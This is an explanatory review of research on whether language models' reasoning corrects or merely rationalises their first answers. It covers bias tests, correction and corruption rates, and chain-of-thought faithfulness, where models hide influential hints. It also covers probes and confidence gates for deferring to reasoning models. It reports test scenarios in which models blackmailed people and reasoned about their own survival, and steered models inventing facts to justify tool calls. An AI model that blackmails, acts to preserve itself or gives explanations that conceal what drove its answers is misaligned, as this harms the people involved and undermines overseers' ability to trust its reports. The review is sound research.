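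In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 of these stereotypes with reasoning off and on. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. For OpenAI, the average fell from 0.41 with GPT-4.1 to 0.13 with o3, but these are different models, so reasoning may not account for all of the drop. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

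Apsel and Jones also tested whether reasoning weakens harmless associations, using words like "cause" and "restore". People rate both as neutral, but "cause" often appears near words such as "damage", and "restore" near words such as "peace". Reasoning made no significant difference to how strongly the models linked these words with pleasant or unpleasant ones, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may instead bring in values that developers emphasised in training, which cover stereotypes but not harmless word associations. That would also fit the shopping results, since a model has probably learned to avoid stereotypes but has no similar reason to ignore a customer satisfaction label.

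The lower scores don't show how the models reached their answers. A model may produce a stereotyped answer internally and then suppress it, which would be a check, or its reasoning may lead it towards a fairer answer from the start. It may also do better on this test and still be biased in other tasks.

### Counting the words of reasoning

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured how much reasoning a model wrote rather than what it chose. They gave the model a pairing rule and asked it to sort a name such as Steve. In one condition the rule contradicted the stereotype, for example "always categorize men as related to family and women as related to career", and in the other it matched the stereotype. They compared the number of reasoning tokens in the two conditions, much as the human test compares reaction times.

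OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 and two open models mostly showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also showed it when sorting flowers and insects, but in the tests on race and gender it wrote more when the rule matched the stereotype. It also refused 21% of all requests, mostly ones that asked for stereotyped pairings. Most of o3-mini's refusals were of requests for pairings that went against a stereotype. Lee and Lai left refusals out of their main comparison because refusals tended to be longer than ordinary answers.

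These results suggest that learned associations affect how some models process an instruction. They don't show that the associations would change a decision, because the instructions fixed the right answer. Token counts also measure deliberation, whereas the human test uses time pressure to limit it. A model may write more because the rule conflicts with an association, or because the instruction is odd and the model rereads it to check for a mistake. Lee and Lai examined what the models wrote and found that it didn't readily explain the differences.

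It's also unclear how well token counts correspond to human effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that, on problems about finding the best explanation, models wrote more on items that took people longer, even after accounting for item length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with invented words, but one model, o4-mini, showed a positive relationship.

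*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more about sentences that people find hard to process, such as those that initially mislead the reader. However, in one of its tests the model often produced roughly 1,000 tokens for the ordinary comparison sentences, which English speakers can judge without analysing the grammar. To measure a model's fast association more directly, researchers could compare the probabilities it gives to "career" and "family" before it writes any reasoning.

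## Does later reasoning check the first response or justify it?

Researchers can often extract a model's first answer before it writes any reasoning. If the model then reasons at length and gives the same answer, it may have tested that answer and found nothing wrong, or it may have only argued for an answer that was never in doubt. The text can look much the same in both cases.

Later reasoning is a useful check only if it can change the action and is more likely to change a wrong response than a right one. An agent that reversed one in five of its choices at random would meet only the first condition.

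### A hundred decisions

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions in one pass and then makes each of them again after reasoning.

| | Right after reasoning | Wrong after reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong at first | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The correction rate is 12 out of 30 (40%) and the corruption rate is 7 out of 70 (10%), so the agent ends up with five more right decisions.

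Published results often give only the total number of right answers before and after review. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, reanalysed a 2024 study in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. The review must have made at least eight right answers wrong, but it could have corrected any number of the nine wrong ones, from none to all. In another version, GPT-4 revised only the answers that were wrong and corrected four.

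Reitich also had Llama 3.2 solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral, in its input. Llama corrected 40% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Since most of its first answers had been right, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 80% of its wrong answers and changed only 6% of its right ones to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Both models were solving the problems again, which isn't quite the same as checking an answer. But the opposite results show that the two rates depend on the combination of models and tasks, so a developer can't measure them once for a model and reuse them elsewhere.

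*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult sets of questions. When the model wrote and answered its own verification questions, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers but changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. With a method that looks up evidence, those rates were 47.1% and 4.5%. At these rates, the first method raises accuracy only if fewer than about 84% of the first answers are right, and the second only if fewer than about 91% are.

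### People's reasons for their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one study, passers-by judged items of clothing laid out in a row and chose the right-most item far more often than the others. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position had affected them when asked. In the best-known version, the items were identical pairs of stockings, so differences in quality can't explain the choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out a plausible cause from general ideas about why anyone would choose such a thing.

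*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that many readings of the stocking case mistake what introspection is supposed to reveal. For instance, a shopper could be right that the last pair seemed finer without being able to notice why. On either reading, the shoppers' explanations couldn't have corrected the effect of position, because the shoppers didn't know about it.

In *The emotional dog and its rational tail*, Haidt (2001) argued that moral judgements generally come from quick, automatic evaluations, and that reasoning is usually "a post hoc construction" produced after the verdict. His best-known evidence is the story of the brother and sister, whom people condemn without being able to say why. Haidt describes the paper as linking newer research to older ideas about the primacy of affect, including Zajonc's. In his model, verdicts can change, but mostly through other people, whose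 arguments and reactions prompt new intuitions, and only rarely through private reflection.

The psychologist Cordelia Fine replied in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that private reasoning has a larger role than Haidt gave it. It can interrupt an automatic judgement, and some automatic judgements come from earlier reasoning that has become habitual. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom had made a similar point in 2003, adding that people outside the laboratory do reason when they face real moral dilemmas. If someone thought hard about eating meat ten years ago and now feels instant disapproval, the reasons they give today come after the feeling, but their earlier reasoning helped produce it. Haidt's evidence is more about what happens in the minutes after a verdict than about where the verdict came from.

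### Right from the start

To test whether deliberation corrects intuition, Wim De Neys and other psychologists have asked people to answer the same problem twice. *Adieu Bias* describes a typical procedure. Participants memorise a pattern of four dots in a grid, then have three seconds to answer a reasoning problem while keeping the pattern in mind. The time limit and the memory task leave little room for deliberation. Participants then answer again with no restrictions. Each person's two answers fall into one of the four cells in the table above.

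If deliberation mainly corrects intuition, most people who reach the right answer should start with a wrong one. In seven studies of the bat-and-ball puzzle, Bago and De Neys (2019) found that many of those who answered "5 cents" after deliberating had already given that answer under pressure. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* summarises similar findings for logical arguments, where people under pressure accepted valid inferences more often than invalid ones.

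Some critics of these experiments think the content or format of the problems explains part of the result. Others think wrong answers come from misunderstanding the problem, not from failing to override an intuition. Nobody knows exactly how tight a limit must be to rule out deliberation, either. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* acknowledges this and reports a repeat of one experiment with a shorter deadline and a harder pattern.

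People also find it hard to correct an error once they know about it. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, participants got an average of 2.7 out of eight trick questions right. When the researchers told them which answers were wrong and let them try again, the average rose to 3.9, which means they corrected about 23% of their errors. Some errors remained because participants couldn't do the mathematics, however carefully they reflected.

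### Reasons that models leave out

Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option C. When the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left such hints out, acknowledging them as little as 25% of the time. It also reports a keyword search on 12 open models that found acknowledgement of the hint in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the corresponding rates for GPT-OSS-120B were 93.0% and 0.0%. A user who sees only the answer and its short explanation may therefore miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its chain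 of thought.

Keyword counts are a crude measure, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention the professor only at the end, when comparing a finished answer with the hint. A keyword search would count this as an admission even if the hint had no effect on the reasoning. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

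In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint influences a model's answer when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. They chose 40 exam questions on which a hint giving a professor's supposed opinion made a version of DeepSeek-R1 at least 10 percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one chain of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They deleted the hint from the question, kept some of the opening sentences of the reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual.

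The hint influenced the written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. It slightly biased many small steps, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks second thoughts, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. Reasoning like this helps produce the answer, but it is a poor check because the influence it should correct has already shaped it.

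### Cutting and replacing the reasoning

A more direct test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran this test on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using four kinds of yes/no question. For questions a model had answered correctly, they replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed.

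The researchers also replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism, every model changed more than half of its answers. These models didn't need written reasoning to answer correctly, but flawed reasoning could still lead them to a wrong answer.

Replacing a model's reasoning with text written by a researcher can also understate what the reasoning does. Macar and colleagues studied test scenarios in which models threatened to expose someone's secrets. Inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern written by the researchers had little effect on how often the models made these threats. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the threats. The model seems to have ignored or quickly overridden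 text that didn't fit what came before.

Some parts of a chain of thought can also affect the outcome more than others. In the blackmail scenario, sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after a few rounds of resampling, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. Someone who read the whole text as an explanation might have concluded that the model acted to preserve itself, but the sentences about survival were closer to justification after the fact.

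### What happens after the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer partway through and then keep going. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight such models. They marked every point where the text gave a possible answer and compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the stretches of reasoning between answers left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

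The 2% understates how often later reasoning fixes a wrong answer, because most of those stretches of reasoning followed answers that were already right. If 85 of 100 first answers are right and later reasoning corrects 3 of the other 15, it corrects 3% of all the answers but 20% of the wrong ones. Still, the models did much of their reviewing where it wasn't needed, reconsidering more often on easy problems than on hard ones.

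Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary language models on solutions that either stopped at the first answer or continued to the sixth. Training on the longer solutions made the models about 4 points more accurate, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. The models hardly improved at revising those answers.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted a model after every sentence of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. When it had to pick a tool, its choice almost never changed. Stopping early saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by 2%. However, 32% is still a substantial share, and a count of changes doesn't show how many were improvements.

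### Reading a choice before the reasoning

In one example from *MicroLens* (2026), the small model Gemma-3-4B received a question about the country where a celebrity was born. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple formula fitted to a network's internal activity to predict something about its output. Cox and colleagues applied one at the last token before the reasoning began. Given one question that the model would later answer "yes" and one that it would answer "no", the probe ranked them correctly at least 98.8% of the time on anachronisms and at least 99.3% on social conduct, but only 69% to 88% on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy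 from 65% to 90%. It slightly lowered the model's accuracy on social conduct.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared a probe with a second language model that read the reasoning and reported when it pointed to an answer. On general exam questions, the probe could predict the answer almost from the beginning, while the second model could identify it only later. On graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together, more closely in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, which suggests that they reflected real uncertainty.

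Esakkiraja and colleagues also tried to change the choice they had detected, which was whether to use a tool. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between cases where the model would call a tool and cases where it wouldn't, then added or subtracted it. At full strength, this changed Qwen3-4B's decisions more often with reasoning than without it. Adding the difference flipped 62% of decisions not to use a tool when the model reasoned and 29% when it didn't. Subtracting it flipped 49% and 18% of decisions to use one, respectively. A signal from an unrelated task flipped none.

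One user had asked the model to play "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. Normally, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With the added signal, it reasoned that the user might want the song and that the function was for volume, then turned the volume up to 100. Two language models classified such explanations. They agreed on 58 cases in which the model had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, settings or wishes to support the new choice. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it.

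### Why an early choice may still be open

When a model's first answers are mostly right, they should predict its final answers well even if reasoning is a good check. Suppose 90 of 100 first answers are right, and reasoning corrects five of the ten errors without spoiling any right answers. The first answer would then match the final one 95% of the time, although reasoning had halved the number of errors. These results therefore don't show that the model had already decided and that its reasoning had no effect.

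The interference experiments also don't show whether reasoning would overturn a model's own first choice when that choice is wrong. Both teams added their signal throughout the reasoning as well, so the signal may have altered each sentence as the model wrote it. The results show only that the reasoning often failed to counteract this outside interference.

Probes that read activity partway through the reasoning can also mislead by picking up the next word instead of the decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles with several named candidates and examined the moment just before Qwen3.5-4B first wrote the name of a wrong one. A probe identified that name 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to predict the final answer from the same moment, was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. But in Qwen3-8B, with different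 questions and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next answer mentioned. Researchers therefore need to test for such alternatives before they can interpret a probe's success.

On the same puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B was right 17.8% of the time when it answered directly and 51.1% when it reasoned first. Its direct answers were no better than chance, so there was no useful first answer for the reasoning to justify.

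An experiment could answer this question for a particular model and task by holding the first response fixed and varying only the reasoning. If a model receives the same prompt 100 times, its internal activity before the first word of reasoning is the same every time. Researchers could record its first answer, let it produce 100 different chains of thought, and measure how the probability of each final answer depends on what it wrote. They would also need runs with the reasoning cut, and runs with meaningless text of the same length, because extra passes through the model might help regardless of the words. If the final answer stayed the same throughout, even on questions where the first answer was wrong, the reasoning would have no effect on it. If the final answer changed, researchers could use the questions with known answers to measure how often reasoning corrects a wrong first answer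 (the correction rate) and how often it replaces a right one with a wrong one (the corruption rate).

### When thinking makes the answer worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, asked 49 students to rate brands of strawberry jam. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that matched expert ratings less closely than the other students' ratings did. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, some evaluated every feature of every course, and the rest did neither. The first two groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the third group's.

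Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, which people then use. A student who had never cared about a jam's texture might start judging by it because she needed a reason to write down. Considering every feature seems to do harm in another way, by making the options look more alike. One objection is that experts have no special authority over what a student enjoys. A follow-up by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) partly answers this by using people's own later satisfaction as the standard. People who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it some weeks later. The follow-up tested a different kind of choice, so it supports the general idea but does not replicate the jam result.

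Language models can also become less accurate when they reason for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks built to produce this effect. In one, a simple counting question comes with irrelevant details that some models try to use. In another, a model predicts students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, it can shift from relying on hours of study, the best predictor, to plausible but weaker predictors such as sleep. Longer reasoning did not make models worse on standard arithmetic tests.

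Review can also introduce errors. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models without built-in reasoning reviewed their answers to questions in materials science. The reviews made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a fault that wasn't there. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it. The loss was largest on easy questions, because more of the first answers were right. Revising more doesn't necessarily help. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that some methods with high rates of self-correction ended with lower accuracy than methods that revised selectively.

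Some of these changes are not clearly errors. If a friend says that some of the guests have left, most people infer that others are still there. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) argues that thinking makes reasoning models more likely to choose the literal reading, which allows that everyone has left. That reading suits a logic exam but could mislead an assistant deciding how much food to order.

In all these tasks, reasoning can easily produce a consideration that sounds relevant, and nothing in the task shows that it isn't. The texture of the jam, the students' sleep and the imagined fault in a right answer are all easy to put into words. The satisfaction label in the grocery shop was also easier to put into words than a preselected product. Often the first response was already based on a better cue, and the reasoning added no information that could improve on it.

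Reasoning helps when it recovers information that a single pass loses. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) tested whether seven models could identify which of two letters appeared more often in a sequence. When the models answered directly, they relied too heavily on the last few letters and scored near chance. When they reasoned first, they gave nearly equal weight to every letter and were more accurate at every sequence length.

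## How can a system tell which responses to check?

Checking a fast response by reasoning can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and it always takes time. A system loses most of the speed it gained by answering quickly if it checks every response, but without any checks it acts on all its mistakes. A gate that decides which responses to check is useful if it selects those for which a check will probably do more good than harm.

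### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a first response is wrong with probability e, and acting on a wrong response causes a loss L. Without a check, the expected loss is e·L. A check fixes a share c of the wrong responses (the correction rate), spoils a share d of the right ones (the corruption rate), and costs k in time and computation. The expected loss with the check is

e·(1 − c)·L + (1 − e)·d·L + k

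Subtracting this from e·L gives the net benefit of checking. The check is worth running when

e·c·L − (1 − e)·d·L − k > 0

As an illustration, let c = 0.8, d = 0.01, L = 100 and k = 2. If the chance of error is 5%, the benefit is 4 − 0.95 − 2 = 1.05, so the system should check. If it is 2%, the benefit is 1.6 − 0.98 − 2 = −1.38, so the system should act at once. The break-even point is

e = (d + k/L) / (c + d) = 0.03 / 0.81, or about 3.7%

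Higher stakes lower the break-even point, which falls to about 1.5% when L is 1,000. But it never falls below d / (c + d), which is about 1.2% here, because higher stakes also make the check's own mistakes more harmful. Checking responses safer than this would be worthwhile only with a more accurate check.

The rule assumes that every error is equally bad, whether the system made it at first or the check introduced it. It also assumes that c, d and k are the same for every response, that one decision doesn't affect the next, and that the system has a good estimate of e.

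*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides measured values of c and d by comparing how Jev, a decision model, and GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model, judged which of two answers was better. On 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, Jev made 75 errors. GPT-6 was right on 60 of those (c = 0.8) and wrong on 9 of the 275 pairs that Jev got right (d = 0.033). On 1,500 easier pairs from RewardBench, GPT-6 was right on 54 pairs that Jev got wrong and wrong on 60 that Jev got right, so sending all of these pairs to GPT-6 would have made the results slightly worse.

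The rates also changed with Jev's confidence, contrary to the rule's assumption. Across three sets of questions, Jev's confidence was below 0.6 on 214. On these, GPT-6 corrected 63 of Jev's 96 errors but replaced about 32 of its 118 right answers with wrong ones. Jev's confidence was 1 on another 2,332 questions, and it got about 51 of them wrong. Both judges were right or both were wrong on all but two of the 2,332, so GPT-6 could have corrected at most two errors. Some of the 51 were probably mistakes in the answer key. Even so, a developer who assumed a correction rate of 0.8 throughout would greatly overestimate how many errors a check could correct among confident answers.

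### Deciding whether to think

Metareasoning is reasoning about whether and how to reason. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treat a computation as worth doing if the expected improvement in the system's action outweighs the time spent computing, so a computation that can't change the action has no value. Working out the exact value of a computation may take longer than the computation itself, so practical systems rely on signals that are quick to compute, such as confidence. SOFAI's metacognitive module roughly compares the slow solver's expected gain with the time it would take.

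The neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain uses uncertainty to choose between habit, which uses stored values, and planning, which calculates them. In their model, each system estimates how uncertain its own values are, and the one with less uncertainty controls the action. Planning controls action early in training because it makes better use of a few experiences. After long training, habit takes over because the stored values have become reliable, while planning still has errors from the approximations needed to look many steps ahead. This would explain why, after extensive training, animals stop changing their behavior when the food is spoiled. But both systems have to produce values before the model can compare them, so choosing habit doesn't save the time spent planning.

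Keramati and colleagues measure planning time by the reward an animal misses while it thinks. In their model, the animal uses its stored values and their uncertainty to estimate how much it could gain if planning showed that another action was better, then compares this with the reward it would miss. If a rat usually earns 0.1 pellets per second and planning takes three seconds, it should plan only if it expects to gain more than 0.3 pellets. When one path is clearly better than the other despite some doubt about its exact value, planning isn't worthwhile because more thought won't change the choice. The model assumes that planning gives accurate values, which amounts to a correction rate of 100% and a corruption rate of zero.

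Many dual-process theorists also hold that people deliberate when they have low confidence in their first answer. Purcell, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Computational models of dual system reasoning*, tested this with data from experiments like De Neys's, in which people answer each problem twice. They fitted six models in which evidence for the logical answer races against evidence for the tempting one until either reaches a threshold. The simplest model, which used the same settings for the first and second answers, fitted about 70% of participants best. A model in which confidence in the first answer changed the threshold for the second fitted a minority better. These preliminary results give only limited support to the idea that confidence controls deliberation.

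### Finding one's own errors

A confidence gate needs sensitivity, which researchers usually measure with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from a system has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

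Two perfectly calibrated models might each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. One, like the first spam filter, gives every answer the same confidence, 80%. Its AUROC is 0.5, and with the numbers in the illustration above, it would have to check all 100 answers. The other assigns 98% confidence to 50 answers, of which 49 are right, and 62% to the remaining 50, of which 31 are right. Its AUROC is 0.78. The 98% answers have a 2% chance of error, which is below the break-even point, so the model can check only the remaining 50 and still examine 19 of its 20 errors.

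A model can also be sensitive without being well calibrated. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model that overstates all of them can still rank its errors well. A developer can't use its confidence as an estimate of e, but can use questions with known answers to find a suitable cut-off for deciding which responses to check.

A model's stated confidence can closely match its accuracy overall without reliably showing which of its answers are wrong. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports that the stated confidence of Kev-4B, a small open decision model, differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking. Yet Kev-4B's AUROC for detecting its own errors on JudgeBench was only 0.63 to 0.66.

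Sensitivity also depends on the task. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 when Jev verified answers to exam questions and 0.68 when it compared two responses.

### Choosing commands in Doom

Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tested the value of sensitivity in the video game Doom. Every half second, a decision model received a text description of the player's surroundings and chose a command, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or going to the exit. Bailo first took 600 such choices from 42 recorded games and compared each model's answers with those of a rule-based program.

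Five decision models with no training on the game were right 54% to 60% of the time, but their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. Bailo then gave the 30% of choices each model was least confident about to Qwen3.6, a reasoning model that was right 69% of the time on its own. The table shows the results for four of the five.

| | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Gain over deferring at random |
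|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |
| Laya, decision version | 59% | 0.77 | 67% | +5 points |
| Laya, base version | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | +15 points |

The least accurate model in the table gave the best combination, while using the confidence of the two most accurate models to choose what to defer worked no better than choosing at random. Turning off Qwen's reasoning cut base Laya's gain over random deferral from 15 points to 7.

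Base Laya's confidence mainly reflected the kind of situation. It was high for fights and doors, which the model handled well, and low for exits and items, which it handled badly. Within each kind, confidence was barely better than chance at separating good answers from bad ones (AUROC 0.52). Confidence like this can still help decide which responses to check when some situations are much harder for a model than others, but it wouldn't help an agent that only had to choose exits.

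The 15-point gain is also somewhat overstated, because Bailo chose the model and the 30% rate using the same questions he used to measure the gain. When he chose them on half of the games and tested them on the other half, the gain was 13 points. With the options in random order, the gain was 8 points, and the combination was no longer more accurate than Qwen alone. Across nine models and both orders, however, higher sensitivity went with larger gains.

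### Sending hard cases to a reasoning judge

When a model judges other models' answers, those answers stay the same while a second model thinks. Subramanian compared 14 decision models with four generative judges, two of which reasoned before judging. The table shows some of the results on JudgeBench; LLMBar, which asks which of two responses follows an instruction better; and RewardBench 2, which asks for the best of four responses.

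| | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 84.6% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 82.3% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 66.6% | 71.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no thinking | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, thinking | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |
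| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 94.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |

The best decision models matched GPT-5.6 when it answered without reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy by almost 9 points on JudgeBench, where a judge often has to work out the right answer, but by less than 2 on LLMBar. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. Jev was about as good as GPT-6 when the text made the verdict clear, for instance when evidence directly supported or contradicted an answer, but on logic puzzles it was right 68.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% for GPT-6. A developer could therefore send every logic puzzle to the reasoning model, however confident Jev is.

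Kev-4B, a decision model, seems to do worse than reasoning judges on JudgeBench mostly because it doesn't reason, rather than because it is smaller. Subramanian compared it with Qwen3.5-4B, a model of the same size built on the same base. Without thinking, Qwen was about as accurate as Kev. With up to 4,000 tokens of thinking, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. But Qwen's median judgement then took 117 seconds, while Kev answered a request with several questions in 0.7 seconds. In 63% of the JudgeBench cases, Qwen reached the limit on its thinking and had to give a verdict immediately.

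Subramanian also tried a gate that sent the first judge's less confident verdicts to Claude Opus 5.5. With Perplexity's pplx-decider as the first judge on LLMBar, the gate sent 17% of the items to Opus, and the combination was right 91.7% of the time. This matched Opus's accuracy at 21% of its cost. However, pplx-decider alone was right 90.0% of the time, and sending 17% of the items at random would have given 90.3%. Out of roughly 290 items, the gate got about four more right than random selection would have.

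The gate was more useful on JudgeBench, where the first judge made more errors. It sent 41% of the items to Opus and raised accuracy from 81.5% to 91.5%, compared with 86.7% for random selection and 94.4% for Opus alone.

In both of these tests, Subramanian chose the confidence threshold using some of the questions and tested it on the rest. This failed on RewardBench 2, where the threshold chosen for Jev sent nothing to Opus and left accuracy at 82.0%, while Opus reached 90.5%. Li and colleagues' threshold for Jev and GPT-5.6 also failed. They chose it using 96 pairs, only 32 from JudgeBench, and on new JudgeBench pairs the combination was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 alone.

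A more cautious method used 100 labelled examples from each new task and allowed for the uncertainty in such a small sample. On two new sets of questions, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of GPT-6's cost.

A system can also do the slow work first and reuse it. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference answer to each question, then asked the decision models whether each response agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench. When Jev judged 16 responses to the same question, this method cost about a sixteenth as much as having GPT-5.6 reason about every response. The method works only if a question has a single answer that the judge can compare with the reference. On requests with precise instructions about form, Kev-4B's accuracy was 28% with a reference and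 50% with a checklist of requirements.

### Confident errors

A gate that checks only low-confidence responses lets every confident error through. Li and colleagues tested Jev on pairs in which the wrong answer was written in a more elaborate style. When its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, Jev was wrong on 26 of 151 such pairs, compared with 7 of 136 when both answers had the same style. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.99 removed most of these errors, but the gate then sent 76% of the pairs to GPT-6. False claims on a web page can also make a model confident in a wrong answer.

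On open-ended responses with no reference text, no confidence threshold would have helped identify which verdicts to check. Jev agreed with human labels 53.5% of the time, close to chance, but its average confidence was 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.50, meaning its confidence was no higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

A second judge may not catch these errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges that graded responses on a scale and found that other judges repeated between 80.5% and 92.8% of the errors Jev made at its highest confidence. A person, or a program that applies exact rules, might catch some of these errors if the checker's own mistakes have different causes.

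A confidence gate can also miss answers that depend on the order of the options. When Li and colleagues reversed the two answers in 1,850 pairs, Jev changed its verdict on 95. Only three of those verdicts had originally had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a gate at that threshold would have caught nearly all of them. But it would have missed 70% of the verdicts that Qwen3.5-27B changed. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83 but added almost nothing for Jev.

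### Thinking while the game goes on

In the second part of the Doom study, the game continued while the reasoning model, Qwen, ran. Qwen needed about 1,300 tokens for a typical decision, so handling 30% of the choices at two choices per second would have required it to generate nearly 800 tokens per second. Bailo therefore used Qwen less often and let each of its plans guide several decisions.

One gate opened when the decision model's confidence stayed low for three choices in a row. Another opened when the player wasn't making progress, for example by hardly moving for five seconds, repeating a command, failing to carry out several commands, or reaching no new part of the map for 15 seconds. When a gate opened, Qwen chose a command such as "explore", which replaced the decision model's choices until it succeeded, became impossible or ran out of time, or until the player lost health rapidly.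 For comparison, Bailo tried a version that always ordered the player to explore when a gate opened, without any reasoning.

The table gives averages over three games of 180 seconds for each version, with the decision version of Laya as the fast model.

| | Map squares visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning, confidence gate | 66 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
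| Reasoning, progress gate | 83 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Reasoning, both gates | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| Always explore, both gates | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 |

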